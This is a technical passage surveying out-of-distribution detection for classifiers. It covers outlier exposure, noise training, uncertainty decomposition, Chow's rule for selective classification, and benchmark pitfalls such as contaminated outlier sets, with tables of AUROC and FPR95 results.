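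Liu and colleagues proposed fine-tuning the energy score with outliers, using a penalty that pushes the score above one value on ID inputs and below a lower value on outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal score then increases linearly with d(x). The penalty therefore sets the overall level of the logits, which cross-entropy leaves undetermined, wherever there are ID or outlier examples.

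To test whether the similarity holds in practice, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the same type of network with each method, using OpenImages as the outliers. The table gives their results for CIFAR-100, with averages over six sets of test outliers, including the two shown. "Discriminator plus classifier" is a network that does both jobs with shared features and multiplies d by m.

| Method | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
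|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MSP | 82.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 76.1% |
| MSP with OE | 90.4% | 35.0% | 89.5% | 76.0% |
| Energy score with outliers | 88.7% | 35.9% | 92.6% | 71.1% |
| Background class, d | 88.4% | 31.1% | 97.4% | 60.5% |
| Background class, d·m | 90.5% | 33.3% | 90.5% | 74.9% |
| Discriminator, d | 84.6% | 31.9% | 97.4% | 47.8% |
| Discriminator plus classifier, d·m | 90.7% | 33.0% | 91.7% | 75.5% |

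The methods that combine d and m performed almost identically, as the theory predicts. None of the methods improved on the ordinary MSP against CIFAR-10. The discriminator did slightly worse than guessing there, probably because the two CIFAR sets resemble each other more than either resembles OpenImages. Any ability the combined scores had to detect CIFAR-10 must therefore have come mainly from the classifier's confidence.

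Training on outliers can also improve the features. In the shared CIFAR-10 network, the class probabilities were trained only on ID data, yet their MSP had a mean FPR95 of 29.3%, compared with 53.0% for an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100, there was almost no difference between the two.

Li and colleagues tested the background class with a very small outlier set. They trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the background class, then tested it on the other CIFAR-100 classes. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They conclude that a background class works only if the training outliers are very similar to the ones that turn up later. But two outlier classes are a harsh test, and the house-number results above show that a large, varied set can help with quite different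 images. The CIFAR-10 column supports their conclusion better, since even nine million varied photographs didn't help there.

### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues trained on noise to avoid having to choose an outlier set. Half of their noise images were random pixels and half were training images with the pixels shuffled. They blurred both kinds, so that neighbouring pixels were similar, and stretched the contrast back to the full range.

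Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) adds the average log of the MSP on noise images to the loss. This term is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) instead searches near each noise image for the point where the network is most confident, and penalises the confidence at that point. The search is a shorter version of the one that had found confident predictions in ordinary networks.

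The table gives the AUROC of networks trained on CIFAR-10. For "worst-case noise", Hein and colleagues ran the full search against each finished network.

| Outliers | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Classrooms | 87.2% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Noise | 82.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Worst-case noise | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |

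Both methods raised the AUROC against house numbers to about 98%, although neither used any real outliers. Pictures of house numbers have little fine detail, so they may resemble blurred noise more than other photographs do. Training on noise did not improve the AUROC against CIFAR-100 or classrooms.

CEDA's result on worst-case noise shows that a sample of outliers can cover very little of the input space. The network assigned almost equal probability to every class on the noise images, but near each one there was another image that it classified with near certainty. ACET fixed this by searching for such images during training, which takes about as much computation as adversarial training. Neither method reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the test error was 8.87% for both the ordinary network and CEDA, and 8.44% for ACET.

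### Softer labels and synthesised outliers

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) question in *AOE* whether an even split is the right target. In their example, a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks is trained with school buses as outliers. A school bus looks much more like a truck than a cat, and they argue that forcing the three probabilities to be equal discards this information and makes ID and OOD inputs harder to separate.

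Adaptive Confidence OE (AOE) softens the network's own output for an outlier with a temperature T above 1 and uses the result as the target. If the logits for a school bus are 4 for truck, 1 for cat and 0 for dog, the probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. At T = 2, the target is 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, whereas OE's target would be 0.33 for each. AOE learns T during training, with a further loss term that pulls the softened output towards an even split. In the version that learns T and the weights together, both terms are zero when the output is even, so an even output is still the optimum for a pure outlier, but AOE changes how hard training pushes towards it.

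Other methods synthesise more varied or more difficult outliers from the real ones. MixOE blends outliers with ID images. DOE transforms outliers to make them harder for the current model, and DAL searches for the worst case among distributions close to that of the outliers. Wan and colleagues compared all of these on ResNet-18 networks. For the CIFAR datasets, the training outliers were Tiny ImageNet photographs from 597 classes. For ImageNet-200, which has 200 of the ImageNet classes, they were photographs from the other 800. The table gives average AUROCs.

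| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| OE | 94.8% | 96.0% | 88.3% | 81.4% | 84.5% | 88.2% |
| Extra class (OCL) | 94.8% | 96.7% | 88.9% | 83.7% | 84.2% | 89.8% |
| MixOE | 88.7% | 91.9% | 81.0% | 76.4% | 82.6% | 88.4% |
| DOE | 94.8% | 94.7% | 86.6% | 84.3% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
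| DAL | 94.4% | 91.9% | 86.0% | 82.4% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| AOE | 95.6% | 97.0% | 88.3% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 89.2% |

On far-OOD inputs for ImageNet-200, every method that trained on outliers did worse than the plain MSP. The training outliers were other ImageNet classes, which closely resemble the near-OOD test images but are less like the far-OOD ones, such as textures. The large near-OOD gains on the CIFAR datasets are also harder to interpret, because one of the two near-OOD test sets, Tiny ImageNet, came from the same source as the training outliers, although its test classes were new.

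Synthesising outliers brought no consistent benefit over plain OE. MixOE did worse than plain OE in five of the six columns. DOE and DAL did better than plain OE on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100 but worse on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10.

AOE did better than OE in five columns and tied in the other, with its largest gain on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100. It isn't clear that this gain comes from preserving relations between classes. Wan and colleagues also trained a network with a random class as the label for each outlier, which gives no information about what the outlier resembles. If every class is equally likely, the expected loss equals OE's. The AUROC was still 83.6%, almost halfway from OE's 81.4% to AOE's 86.0%. Results for OE and random labels varied by more than a point between runs, so part of the difference may be chance.

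### The cost to accuracy

Like Meinke and Hein's formula, OE's ideal output never changes the predicted class. In most experiments, the effect on ID accuracy has been small. Hendrycks and colleagues measured a CIFAR-10 error rate of 5.16% before fine-tuning with OE and 5.27% after. Training with OE from the start lowered the error to 4.26%. Wan and colleagues found a slightly larger drop in accuracy, from 95.1% to 94.6%.

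Li and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one of them with OE, using the same 597 classes of Tiny ImageNet as outliers. OE improved detection for most sets of new classes but not for MNIST, probably because handwritten digits look unlike the photographs in the outlier set. They also report that ID accuracy dropped significantly with OE, and that accuracy under covariate shift fell by more than 10%.

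The formula for the ideal output suggests how this could happen. A picture of a cat in an unusual style may have almost no density under the training distribution. If the network treats it as similar to the outliers, it will give all the classes nearly equal probabilities, and small errors can then decide the label. The classifier would then raise a false alarm and also be more likely to mislabel the picture.

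## Doubt about the label and doubt about the input

A low MSP can mean that a classifier can't choose between its known classes, or that the input belongs to none of them. Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known class is right, from OOD uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the input came from the training distribution. Either can occur without the other. The table gives an example of each combination for a cat-dog classifier.

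| | Sure of the label | Unsure of the label |
|---|---|---|
| ID | A clear photograph of a cat | A photograph of a cat and a dog together |
| OOD | An aeroplane that gets 95% for cat | An aeroplane that gets an even split |

A threshold on the MSP accepts both pictures in the "sure" column and flags both in the "unsure" column. The photograph of two animals is then a false alarm, and the aeroplane classified as a cat goes undetected.

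Li and colleagues argue that every score computed from the logits is flawed because it measures uncertainty about the label, while the detector treats it as uncertainty about whether the input is out-of-distribution. Learning to tell trucks from cars doesn't require a classifier to learn what distinguishes dogs from both. In one demonstration, they trained a small network on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 and then gave it pictures of dogs. The network confidently labelled dogs as trucks, and its confidence scores for dogs and real trucks had nearly the same distribution, so no threshold could separate the two.

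### How often the two kinds of doubt come apart

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but many show objects from several classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes that don't overlap with the training classes. Logit-based scores separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 60%. Uncertainty about the label is reasonable for the multi-label images, but a detector using these scores treats it as a sign of novelty.

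These images were selected for having several possible labels, so the scores do better than 60% on ImageNet as a whole. But the scores can barely distinguish an ambiguous familiar image from an unfamiliar one.

The opposite error occurs with images in the "striped" category of Textures, a collection of pictures of patterns and surfaces. Networks trained on ImageNet were as confident on these images as on ImageNet images, and every logit-based score did about as well as guessing. The same scores do much better than guessing on Textures overall.

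Li and colleagues measured FPR95 for 14 ImageNet networks against ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photographs. The MSP accepted 66.5% of the outliers on average, and the maximum logit, energy and entropy scores each accepted more than 60%. Larger networks with more pretraining did better. On ImageNet-OOD, the MSP's FPR95 was 83.2% with a ResNet-18 and 56.2% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer pretrained on internet-scale data.

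Li and colleagues attribute these misses to low label uncertainty on outliers, but label uncertainty on ID images also contributes. To accept 95% of ImageNet images, a detector needs a threshold low enough to accept most of the ambiguous ones, so an outlier can pass without getting a confident label.

The same problem appears in text. Li and colleagues tested a version of the language model BART trained on Multi-NLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on ID data. At the threshold that accepted 95% of ID sentence pairs, the four logit-based scores accepted 95.0% to 95.7% of the pairs in SNLI, a set based on image captions, which is no better than guessing. They accepted 82.6% to 88.4% of the pairs in QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia articles.

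The SNLI result is less damaging than it looks because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI. This is therefore a covariate shift, and a confident answer may well be correct. Li and colleagues themselves point out that users often want a model to handle such inputs rather than flag them.

### The oracle test

A better score could help only if the network's features contain the information that the logits lack. To estimate how much of it they contain, Li and colleagues used labelled ID and OOD examples to train an "oracle", a linear classifier that separates the two using the network's features. A real detector doesn't have labelled examples of both. If even the oracle can't separate some ID and OOD inputs, their features probably overlap, and other scores computed from those features are unlikely to separate them either.

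The remaining error is 100% minus the oracle's AUROC on held-out inputs. In tests on 12 networks with ImageNet-OOD as the outliers, it shrank very slowly as the networks and their training sets grew, and it was still over 5% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2. A non-linear classifier might separate inputs that a linear one can't, so Li and colleagues' description of this error as irreducible is slightly too strong. But the oracle has an advantage over the density model that Pearce and colleagues used to measure feature overlap, because it learns from the outliers directly.

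In a small network, the features of outliers and training classes can overlap almost completely. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 and used dogs as the outliers. The network had learned nothing that separates dogs from cats, so their features coincided. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

Real detectors also fall well short of the oracle, largely because they can't identify which features matter. Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the main directions in which the ID and OOD features varied, and kept whichever number of directions worked best for each outlier set. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so choosing the right ones requires knowing the outliers.

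Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap using a different signal, the change in a transformer's internal summary of an input when some of its attention heads are switched off. In 19 tests on seven datasets, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels had AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector fitted to ID data alone matched it. In the hardest test, where the outliers were newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the classifier reached 88.2% and the detectors reached 51% to 60%.

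### Uncertainty about the weights

Ensembles and Bayesian methods try to separate the two kinds of doubt by comparing the predictions of many plausible networks. If every network gives a photograph 50% for cat and 50% for dog, the picture itself is ambiguous. If half the networks are sure of cat and half are sure of dog, the average is still an even split, but the doubt is about which network to believe. Researchers call ambiguity in the data aleatoric uncertainty, and doubt about the right network epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of the average prediction is the sum of the two:

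entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + epistemic uncertainty

An even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.693 nats. If every network predicts that split, the average entropy is also 0.693 and the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If half the networks are 99% sure of one class and half are 99% sure of the other, their averaged prediction is still an even split, but the average entropy is 0.056, which leaves an epistemic uncertainty of 0.637.

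Li and colleagues object to using epistemic uncertainty as a score for OOD detection because it shrinks as the training set grows. The score seems natural because different networks' predictions should differ most where the networks have no data. But with enough photographs of cats and dogs, only one setting of the weights remains plausible, so the predictions no longer differ, even for aeroplanes, which are still just as OOD.

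Averaging over a weight with a variance of 1 gave a confidence of 0.95 at x = 5, outside the training data, in the earlier one-input model with a logit difference of 2x. The variance of an estimated weight is typically inversely proportional to the number of training examples. With a hundred times as many examples, the variance is 0.01 and the confidence at x = 5 is 0.9999, almost the same as without averaging.

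Li and colleagues observed the same effect with the Bayesian last layer of Kristiadi and colleagues. They trained it on the features of a ResNet-18 to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, its performance fell towards that of an ordinary last layer.

The features in this experiment were fixed, so enough data could determine the few remaining weights. This may not happen when all the network's weights are uncertain. No amount of data at 0 and 1 can distinguish the classifier F from G, so epistemic uncertainty would persist at 0.5. Its size would depend on how plausible F and G seemed before training, which is an assumption about extrapolation that we can't test with the ID data.

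The distinction has also been hard to find in practice. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, ran each classifier 50 times with random units switched off, a substitute for an ensemble that takes less compute. They expected the epistemic measure to do better on new classes and the aleatoric one to do better on ordinary test images. The aleatoric measure generally did better on ordinary images, but the epistemic one had no corresponding advantage under distribution shift.

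### The density ratio as the ideal score

Like the discriminator trained on outliers, the ideal OOD detector ranks inputs by the density ratio r = p_out(x)/p_in(x) and treats those with low values as familiar. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) note in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* that, by a standard result of Neyman and Pearson, no other score accepts fewer outliers at the same false alarm rate.

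Knowing the ID density exactly isn't enough to compute the ratio of outlier density to ID density. Li and colleagues give an example in which ID inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and outliers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The inputs −2 and 2 have the same ID density, but the ratio is 0.0025 at −2 and 7.4 at 2. Ranking inputs by the ratio gives an AUROC of 92%, compared with 86% for ranking them by ID density. If the outliers were centred on −2 instead, the ID data would look the same, but the same ratio-based ranking would give an AUROC of only 8%.

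Any detector built from ID data alone therefore relies on an assumption about the outliers. Thresholding the ID density is optimal if the outliers are spread evenly over the input space. Thresholding the MSP works if outliers tend to fall where the known classes are hard to tell apart. The criticism by Li and colleagues is correct, but no method that trains only on ID data avoids such an assumption. Outlier exposure also makes one, through its choice of training outliers.

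The MSP's assumption can fail badly. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, analyse a classifier that meets one class it never saw in training. Suppose a cat-dog classifier also receives foxes, and that the true probabilities for three pictures are as follows:

| Cat | Dog | Fox | MSP of an ideal cat-dog classifier |
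|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The cat-dog classifier divides the probabilities of cat and dog by their sum, which removes all information about the fox. The top two pictures get the same MSP, although one is nine times as likely to be a fox. The bottom picture looks the most familiar by this score. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that in some cases no threshold on the MSP reproduces the optimal decisions. They add that the maximum logit can fail for the same reason.

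### Chow's rule

Someone who uses a classifier may care more about whether to trust the label than about where the input came from. The MSP is the right score for selective classification, in which the classifier can abstain on inputs it is likely to get wrong.

Suppose a correct label costs nothing, a wrong label costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the classifier's p(y|x) is correct, its best guess is the most probable class, which is wrong with probability 1 − MSP. The expected cost of answering is therefore 1 − MSP. Abstaining is cheaper if:

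1 − MSP > c, or equivalently MSP < 1 − c

Under Chow's rule, if the loss from abstaining is a tenth of the loss from an error, the threshold is 0.9. With the loss from an error set to 1, labeling a photograph with an MSP of 0.95 has an expected loss of 0.05, so the classifier should label it. At an MSP of 0.8 the expected loss is 0.2, so the classifier should pass the photograph to a person.

Chow's rule also applies to the scoring that Plaut and colleagues used for language models, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −2 for an error. Compared with a correct answer, abstaining loses one point and an error loses three, so c is 1/3 and the threshold for a calibrated model is 2/3.

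In this setting, rejecting the photograph of a cat and a dog is no longer a false alarm. If only one label counts as correct and both are equally likely, the classifier has a 50% chance of error and should abstain. Franc and colleagues restate the general result that, when there are no OOD inputs, ranking inputs by their probability of error gives the lowest possible error rate for any given share accepted.

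The rule doesn't help with the aeroplane image to which the classifier assigns a 95% probability of being a cat. Chow's formula gives an expected loss of 0.05 for labelling it, but the label is certain to be wrong. The formula assumes that p(y|x) is correct, and cross-entropy training gives no reason to expect that away from the training data.

### Adding outliers to the decision

Chow's calculation can include outliers. Suppose that a share π of all inputs are OOD, that labelling an outlier costs e and that flagging it costs nothing. As before, m is the largest true class probability. At an input x, ID inputs have weight (1 − π)p_in(x) and OOD inputs have weight πp_out(x). The costs, before dividing by the total weight, are:

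answering: (1 − π)p_in(x)(1 − m) + πp_out(x)e

abstaining: (1 − π)p_in(x)c

Dividing both by (1 − π)p_in(x) shows that the classifier should answer if:

(1 − m) + e · π/(1 − π) · r ≤ c

The left side adds the risk of choosing the wrong known class to the risk that the input belongs to no known class. Franc and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal, and Narasimhan and colleagues derive one of the same form. With no outliers, the rule reduces to Chow's rule. If mistakes on ID inputs don't matter, it depends only on the density ratio.

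The rule is equivalent to an MSP threshold that varies by input. The table shows the threshold when one input in ten is an outlier, labelling an outlier counts as much as any other error, and c is 0.1.

| Density ratio r | Lowest MSP to accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 |
| 0.1 | 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 0.956 |
| 0.9 | 1.000 |
| Above 0.9 | None |

Neither the probability of error nor the density ratio is sufficient alone. Franc and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, requiring a selector to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of outliers. A selector using only the probability of error couldn't meet both limits at any threshold. When the selector used only the density ratio, the classifier mislabelled 15.7% of the accepted ID inputs. Combining the two quantities lowered this to 13.3%.

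Although the form of the best rule is known, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in *SCOD* that no algorithm using ID data alone can guarantee learning a near-optimal rule for every pair of ID and OOD distributions. The proof covers any family of rules with at least two different ways of choosing which inputs to accept. It extends the results of Fang and colleagues on OOD detection to the combined task.

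### Why better OOD detection can catch fewer errors

A detector can improve its AUROC for OOD detection by giving higher scores to ID images that the classifier gets wrong. This helps to separate ID from OOD inputs, but it makes errors harder to catch. Suppose a classifier labels two ID pictures correctly and one incorrectly, and also receives an outlier. Two scores rank the four pictures from most to least familiar:

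| Rank | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Correct | Error |
| 3 | Outlier | Correct |
| 4 | Error | Outlier |

Score B has an AUROC of 100% for OOD detection, while score A has 67%. But a system that accepts the top two pictures makes no mistakes with score A and one with score B.

In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) found this pattern in a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with iNaturalist images as the outliers. The energy score separated all in-distribution images from the outliers better than the maximum softmax probability did. The two scores were about equally good at separating only the correctly classified images from the outliers. The energy score's advantage came from ranking misclassified in-distribution images closer to correctly classified ones.

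They proposed a combined score, SIRC (softmax information retaining combination), which mostly follows a softmax-based score S₁ and lowers it when a second score S₂ is unusually low:

S(x) = −(S₁max − S₁(x)) · (1 + exp(−b(S₂(x) − a)))

S₁ is the MSP or negative entropy, and S₁max is its highest possible value. S₂ is either the size of the feature vector or the negative of the vector's "residual", the part outside the main directions of the ID features. The constants a and b come from ID data alone. a is three standard deviations below the ID mean of S₂, and b is one divided by that standard deviation.

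For an input with an MSP of 0.95, the combined score is −0.05 × 1.05, or about −0.052, when S₂ is at its ID mean, so S₂ has almost no effect. When S₂ is three standard deviations below its mean, the score is −0.10. At six, it is −1.05, about as low as an MSP of zero would give with an average S₂. If S₂ doesn't help detect some kind of outlier, but isn't unusually low for it, the detector still behaves much like the MSP.

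The table gives results for the same ResNet-50, which had an error rate of 19%. It compares correctly classified ID images with misclassified ones and, separately, with outliers. The outlier results are averages over nine outlier sets. FPR95 uses a threshold that accepts 95% of the correctly classified images. The ViM detector combines the energy score with the residual.

| Score | AUROC, errors | AUROC, outliers | FPR95, errors | FPR95, outliers |
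|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4% | 91.0% | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Energy | 82.1% | 92.1% | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 80.6% | 92.3% | 78.1% | 38.1% |
| SIRC (entropy and residual) | 90.1% | 93.4% | 54.0% | 30.1% |

On average, the energy score and ViM detected outliers slightly better than the MSP, but they were much worse at detecting errors. Their gains also depended on the type of outlier. ViM accepted 0.3% of noise images, while the MSP accepted 56.8%. But ViM accepted 80.3% of images from similar ImageNet classes, compared with 59.7% for the MSP.

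The best choice therefore depends on how common outliers are and how much harm they cause. Xia and Bouganis varied both and found that the MSP was best when ordinary errors caused most of the harm. As outliers became more important, the energy score and ViM could outperform it, mainly when the outliers were very different from the training data. SIRC improved on the MSP most consistently.

SIRC multiplies its two parts, whereas the optimal rule adds them. Xia and Bouganis considered adding the scores but found that this weakened error detection too much. Their finding is compatible with the optimal rule, because addition is optimal when the second quantity is the true density ratio, and the residual is only a rough substitute for that ratio.

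Narasimhan and colleagues tested an additive rule that also needs only ID data, and gave an accepted outlier three times the penalty of an error. On ImageNet, with the residual as the second score, their rule had a lower average penalty than SIRC and the MSP on five of eight outlier sets, but did worse than both on the other three. One of those three was ImageNet-O, whose creators chose images that fool a trained network. The rule's average penalty there was 0.378, compared with 0.325 for the MSP.

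The density ratio is easier to estimate with a sample of the inputs that a deployed system receives. Franc and colleagues train a second classifier to distinguish the ID training data from an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD inputs, and calculate the ratio from its output. This method, POSCOD, did better than SIRC and existing OOD detectors in their tests, but it relies on later outliers being similar to those in the mixture. When Narasimhan and colleagues tested a similar method on outliers that differed from those in its training mixture, their version that used only ID data often did better.

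### Detecting failures from every source

Jaeger and colleagues argue that OOD benchmarks often don't measure what their designers want. Papers usually justify OOD detection by the need to catch a classifier's failures, but then test whether a score can identify which dataset an image came from. In their example, a classifier distinguishes apes from bears. There is no failure to detect when it correctly labels an ape of an unfamiliar breed. But when it mistakes a familiar ape for a bear, an OOD benchmark rewards the detector for accepting the image, even though the classifier failed.

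They compared scores by the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds. The tests covered ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. For the new-class tests, they removed misclassified ID images so that the results would reflect only the new classes. The table gives some of the results for convolutional networks; lower is better.

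| Training data | Test | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | Ordinary images | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary images | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted images | 28.9% | 31.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | New classes from CIFAR-10 | 31.2% | 31.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 32.1% | 27.0% |
| House numbers | New classes from CIFAR-10 | 5.5% | 5.2% |

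None of the published methods tested beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of failures. Scores designed for OOD detection did best mainly on new classes that looked very different from the training data. With a pretrained transformer on ordinary iWildCam images, the Mahalanobis distance had an average error rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.6% for the MSP.

Later work also finds that different scores suit the two tasks. Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks and found that the MSP was highly sensitive to whether a prediction was correct. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods optimised for OOD detection were generally worse at detecting failures. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for evaluating the two tasks together, since most metrics still treat them separately.

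Some comparisons may also understate how well the MSP works, because computers round very high softmax probabilities to exactly 1. Jaeger and colleagues found that this rounding affected results even at the usual 32-bit precision, especially for accurate transformers. On CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit precision raised a transformer's AUROC for detecting its own errors from 85.9% to 94.9%, without any change to the network.

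## How the scores compare on recent benchmarks

The same score can perform well in one paper and poorly in another. Hassan and colleagues measured average AUROCs of 96.0% for ASH and 94.2% for the energy score on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues used the same architecture and training data, but their averages on far-OOD inputs were 78.5% for ASH and 91.2% for energy.

Each team trained its own networks, and the two tuned ASH differently and used different outliers. Hassan and colleagues' test sets include resized pictures from LSUN, a collection of scenes. Zhang and colleagues left these out because they contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. It is hard to tell which of these differences reversed the order.

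### A shared protocol

*OpenOOD v1.5* removes most of these differences by testing every score on the same networks and the same cleaned outlier sets. For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are NINCO and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet collection. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a set of varied web photographs.

The table gives AUROCs from a ResNet-18 for the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The last row gives the range across three detectors that compare an input's features with those of the training data: the Mahalanobis distance, the distance to the nearest training examples, and ViM.

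| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| MSP with fitted temperature | 88.1% | 91.0% | 80.9% | 78.7% | 77.1% | 87.6% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 79.9% | 79.3% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| Maximum logit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 81.1% | 79.7% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 80.9% | 79.8% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
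| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 80.8% | 80.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 80.6% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Feature-based (range) | 84.2–90.6% | 89.7–93.5% | 58.7–80.2% | 69.4–82.4% | 55.4–72.1% | 74.3–92.7% |

On near-OOD inputs, no other logit-based score beats the MSP by more than 2.2 points. The large gains are on far-OOD inputs for ImageNet, where the maximum logit and energy score add about four points and ASH adds more than ten. Zhang and colleagues suggest that near-OOD detection has improved more slowly partly because researchers mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data.

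Small differences in the table mean little. On near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, the MSP and the energy score differ by less than half a point, which is about the standard deviation of the energy score's result over three training runs. The ImageNet figures come from a single network, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

These results are from 2023, but recent work has reproduced some of them. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) ran its own versions of the detectors on the same ResNet-50 and matched the near-OOD figures for four of them almost exactly. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* found a broadly similar ranking on CIFAR-100. OpenOOD also runs a public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), with separate rankings for six benchmarks.

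Some recent comparisons do not rerun the older methods. Yahiaoui and colleagues take some results from the leaderboard and others from the original papers, so two rows of the same table may come from different set-ups.

### Familiar objects among the outliers

Outlier sets that contain ID objects make good detectors look bad. Suppose that a share c of the supposed outliers are really familiar images and score like any other ID image. A perfect detector ranks ID images above all the true outliers, but above the familiar ones only half the time:

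AUROC = (1 − c) · 1 + c · 0.5 = 1 − c/2

With c = 0.595, the share of familiar images that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in Places, the perfect detector gets an AUROC of 70.3% and an FPR95 of 56.5%. A detector with an AUROC of 80% on the true outliers would get 62.2% overall. The contamination therefore shrinks a 20-point difference between the two detectors to about 8 points, so small differences in how they score the familiar images can determine which ranks higher.

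Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to avoid this problem, and checked its 5,879 images by hand. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports that cleaning 11 popular outlier sets lowered FPR95 on all of them, and that the average fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. The reduction was 0.7 points for a set of plants and 25.1 points for Species, a set of photographs of organisms.

Clean outliers can still be very hard to detect. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* also introduces a benchmark whose outliers come from ImageNet's own validation set, the same source as the ID images. Across all the networks and 21 detectors tested, the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%. EVA02-L, a large transformer, had a mean FPR95 of 21.2% on other outlier sets but 65.0% on this one. Variants of the Mahalanobis distance were the best detectors, or within 2.3 points of the best, on every network. Methods that reshape activations or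 weights were the weakest group.

### New classes and new styles

If the outliers differ from the training data in both content and style, a high AUROC doesn't show which difference the detector detected. Zhang and colleagues limit this problem by including at least one near-OOD set from the same source as the ID data, such as CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10. ImageNet-OOD likewise takes its outliers from new classes in the larger ImageNet collection.

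Another test is whether detectors wrongly reject familiar classes in a new style. In what Zhang and colleagues call full-spectrum detection, the ID test set also contains corrupted images, images in other artistic styles and newly collected photographs of the same classes. With these images added, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods on ImageNet fell by more than 10%, and that of the MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%.

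The ranking also changed, although both tests used the same network and outliers. The MSP was 3.1 points ahead of GradNorm, a score based on the size of a gradient, in the standard test but 1.9 points behind it in the full-spectrum test.

Whether these extra rejections are mistakes depends on what the detector is for. The network's accuracy was 76.2% on the ordinary ID images and 54.4% on the enlarged set, so it mislabelled many of the altered images. Someone who wants to avoid wrong labels would want the detector to reject the mislabelled images.

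### Tuning on outliers

ODIN's results can depend heavily on how it is tuned. Liang and colleagues tuned it on images from each outlier set, while Zhang and colleagues chose its settings on separate outliers whose classes don't appear in the test. Tuned the second way, ODIN did worse than the MSP on near-OOD inputs for all three datasets in the table, but better on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

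The outliers used for tuning come from OpenImage-O for ImageNet and from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR datasets. Other images from both sources appear in the tests. This could help scores with adjustable settings, such as ODIN and ASH, but not the MSP, which has nothing to tune.

*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* deliberately gives some older methods an unfair advantage by choosing their settings on the test outliers. If a new method still outperforms them, poor tuning can't be the reason.

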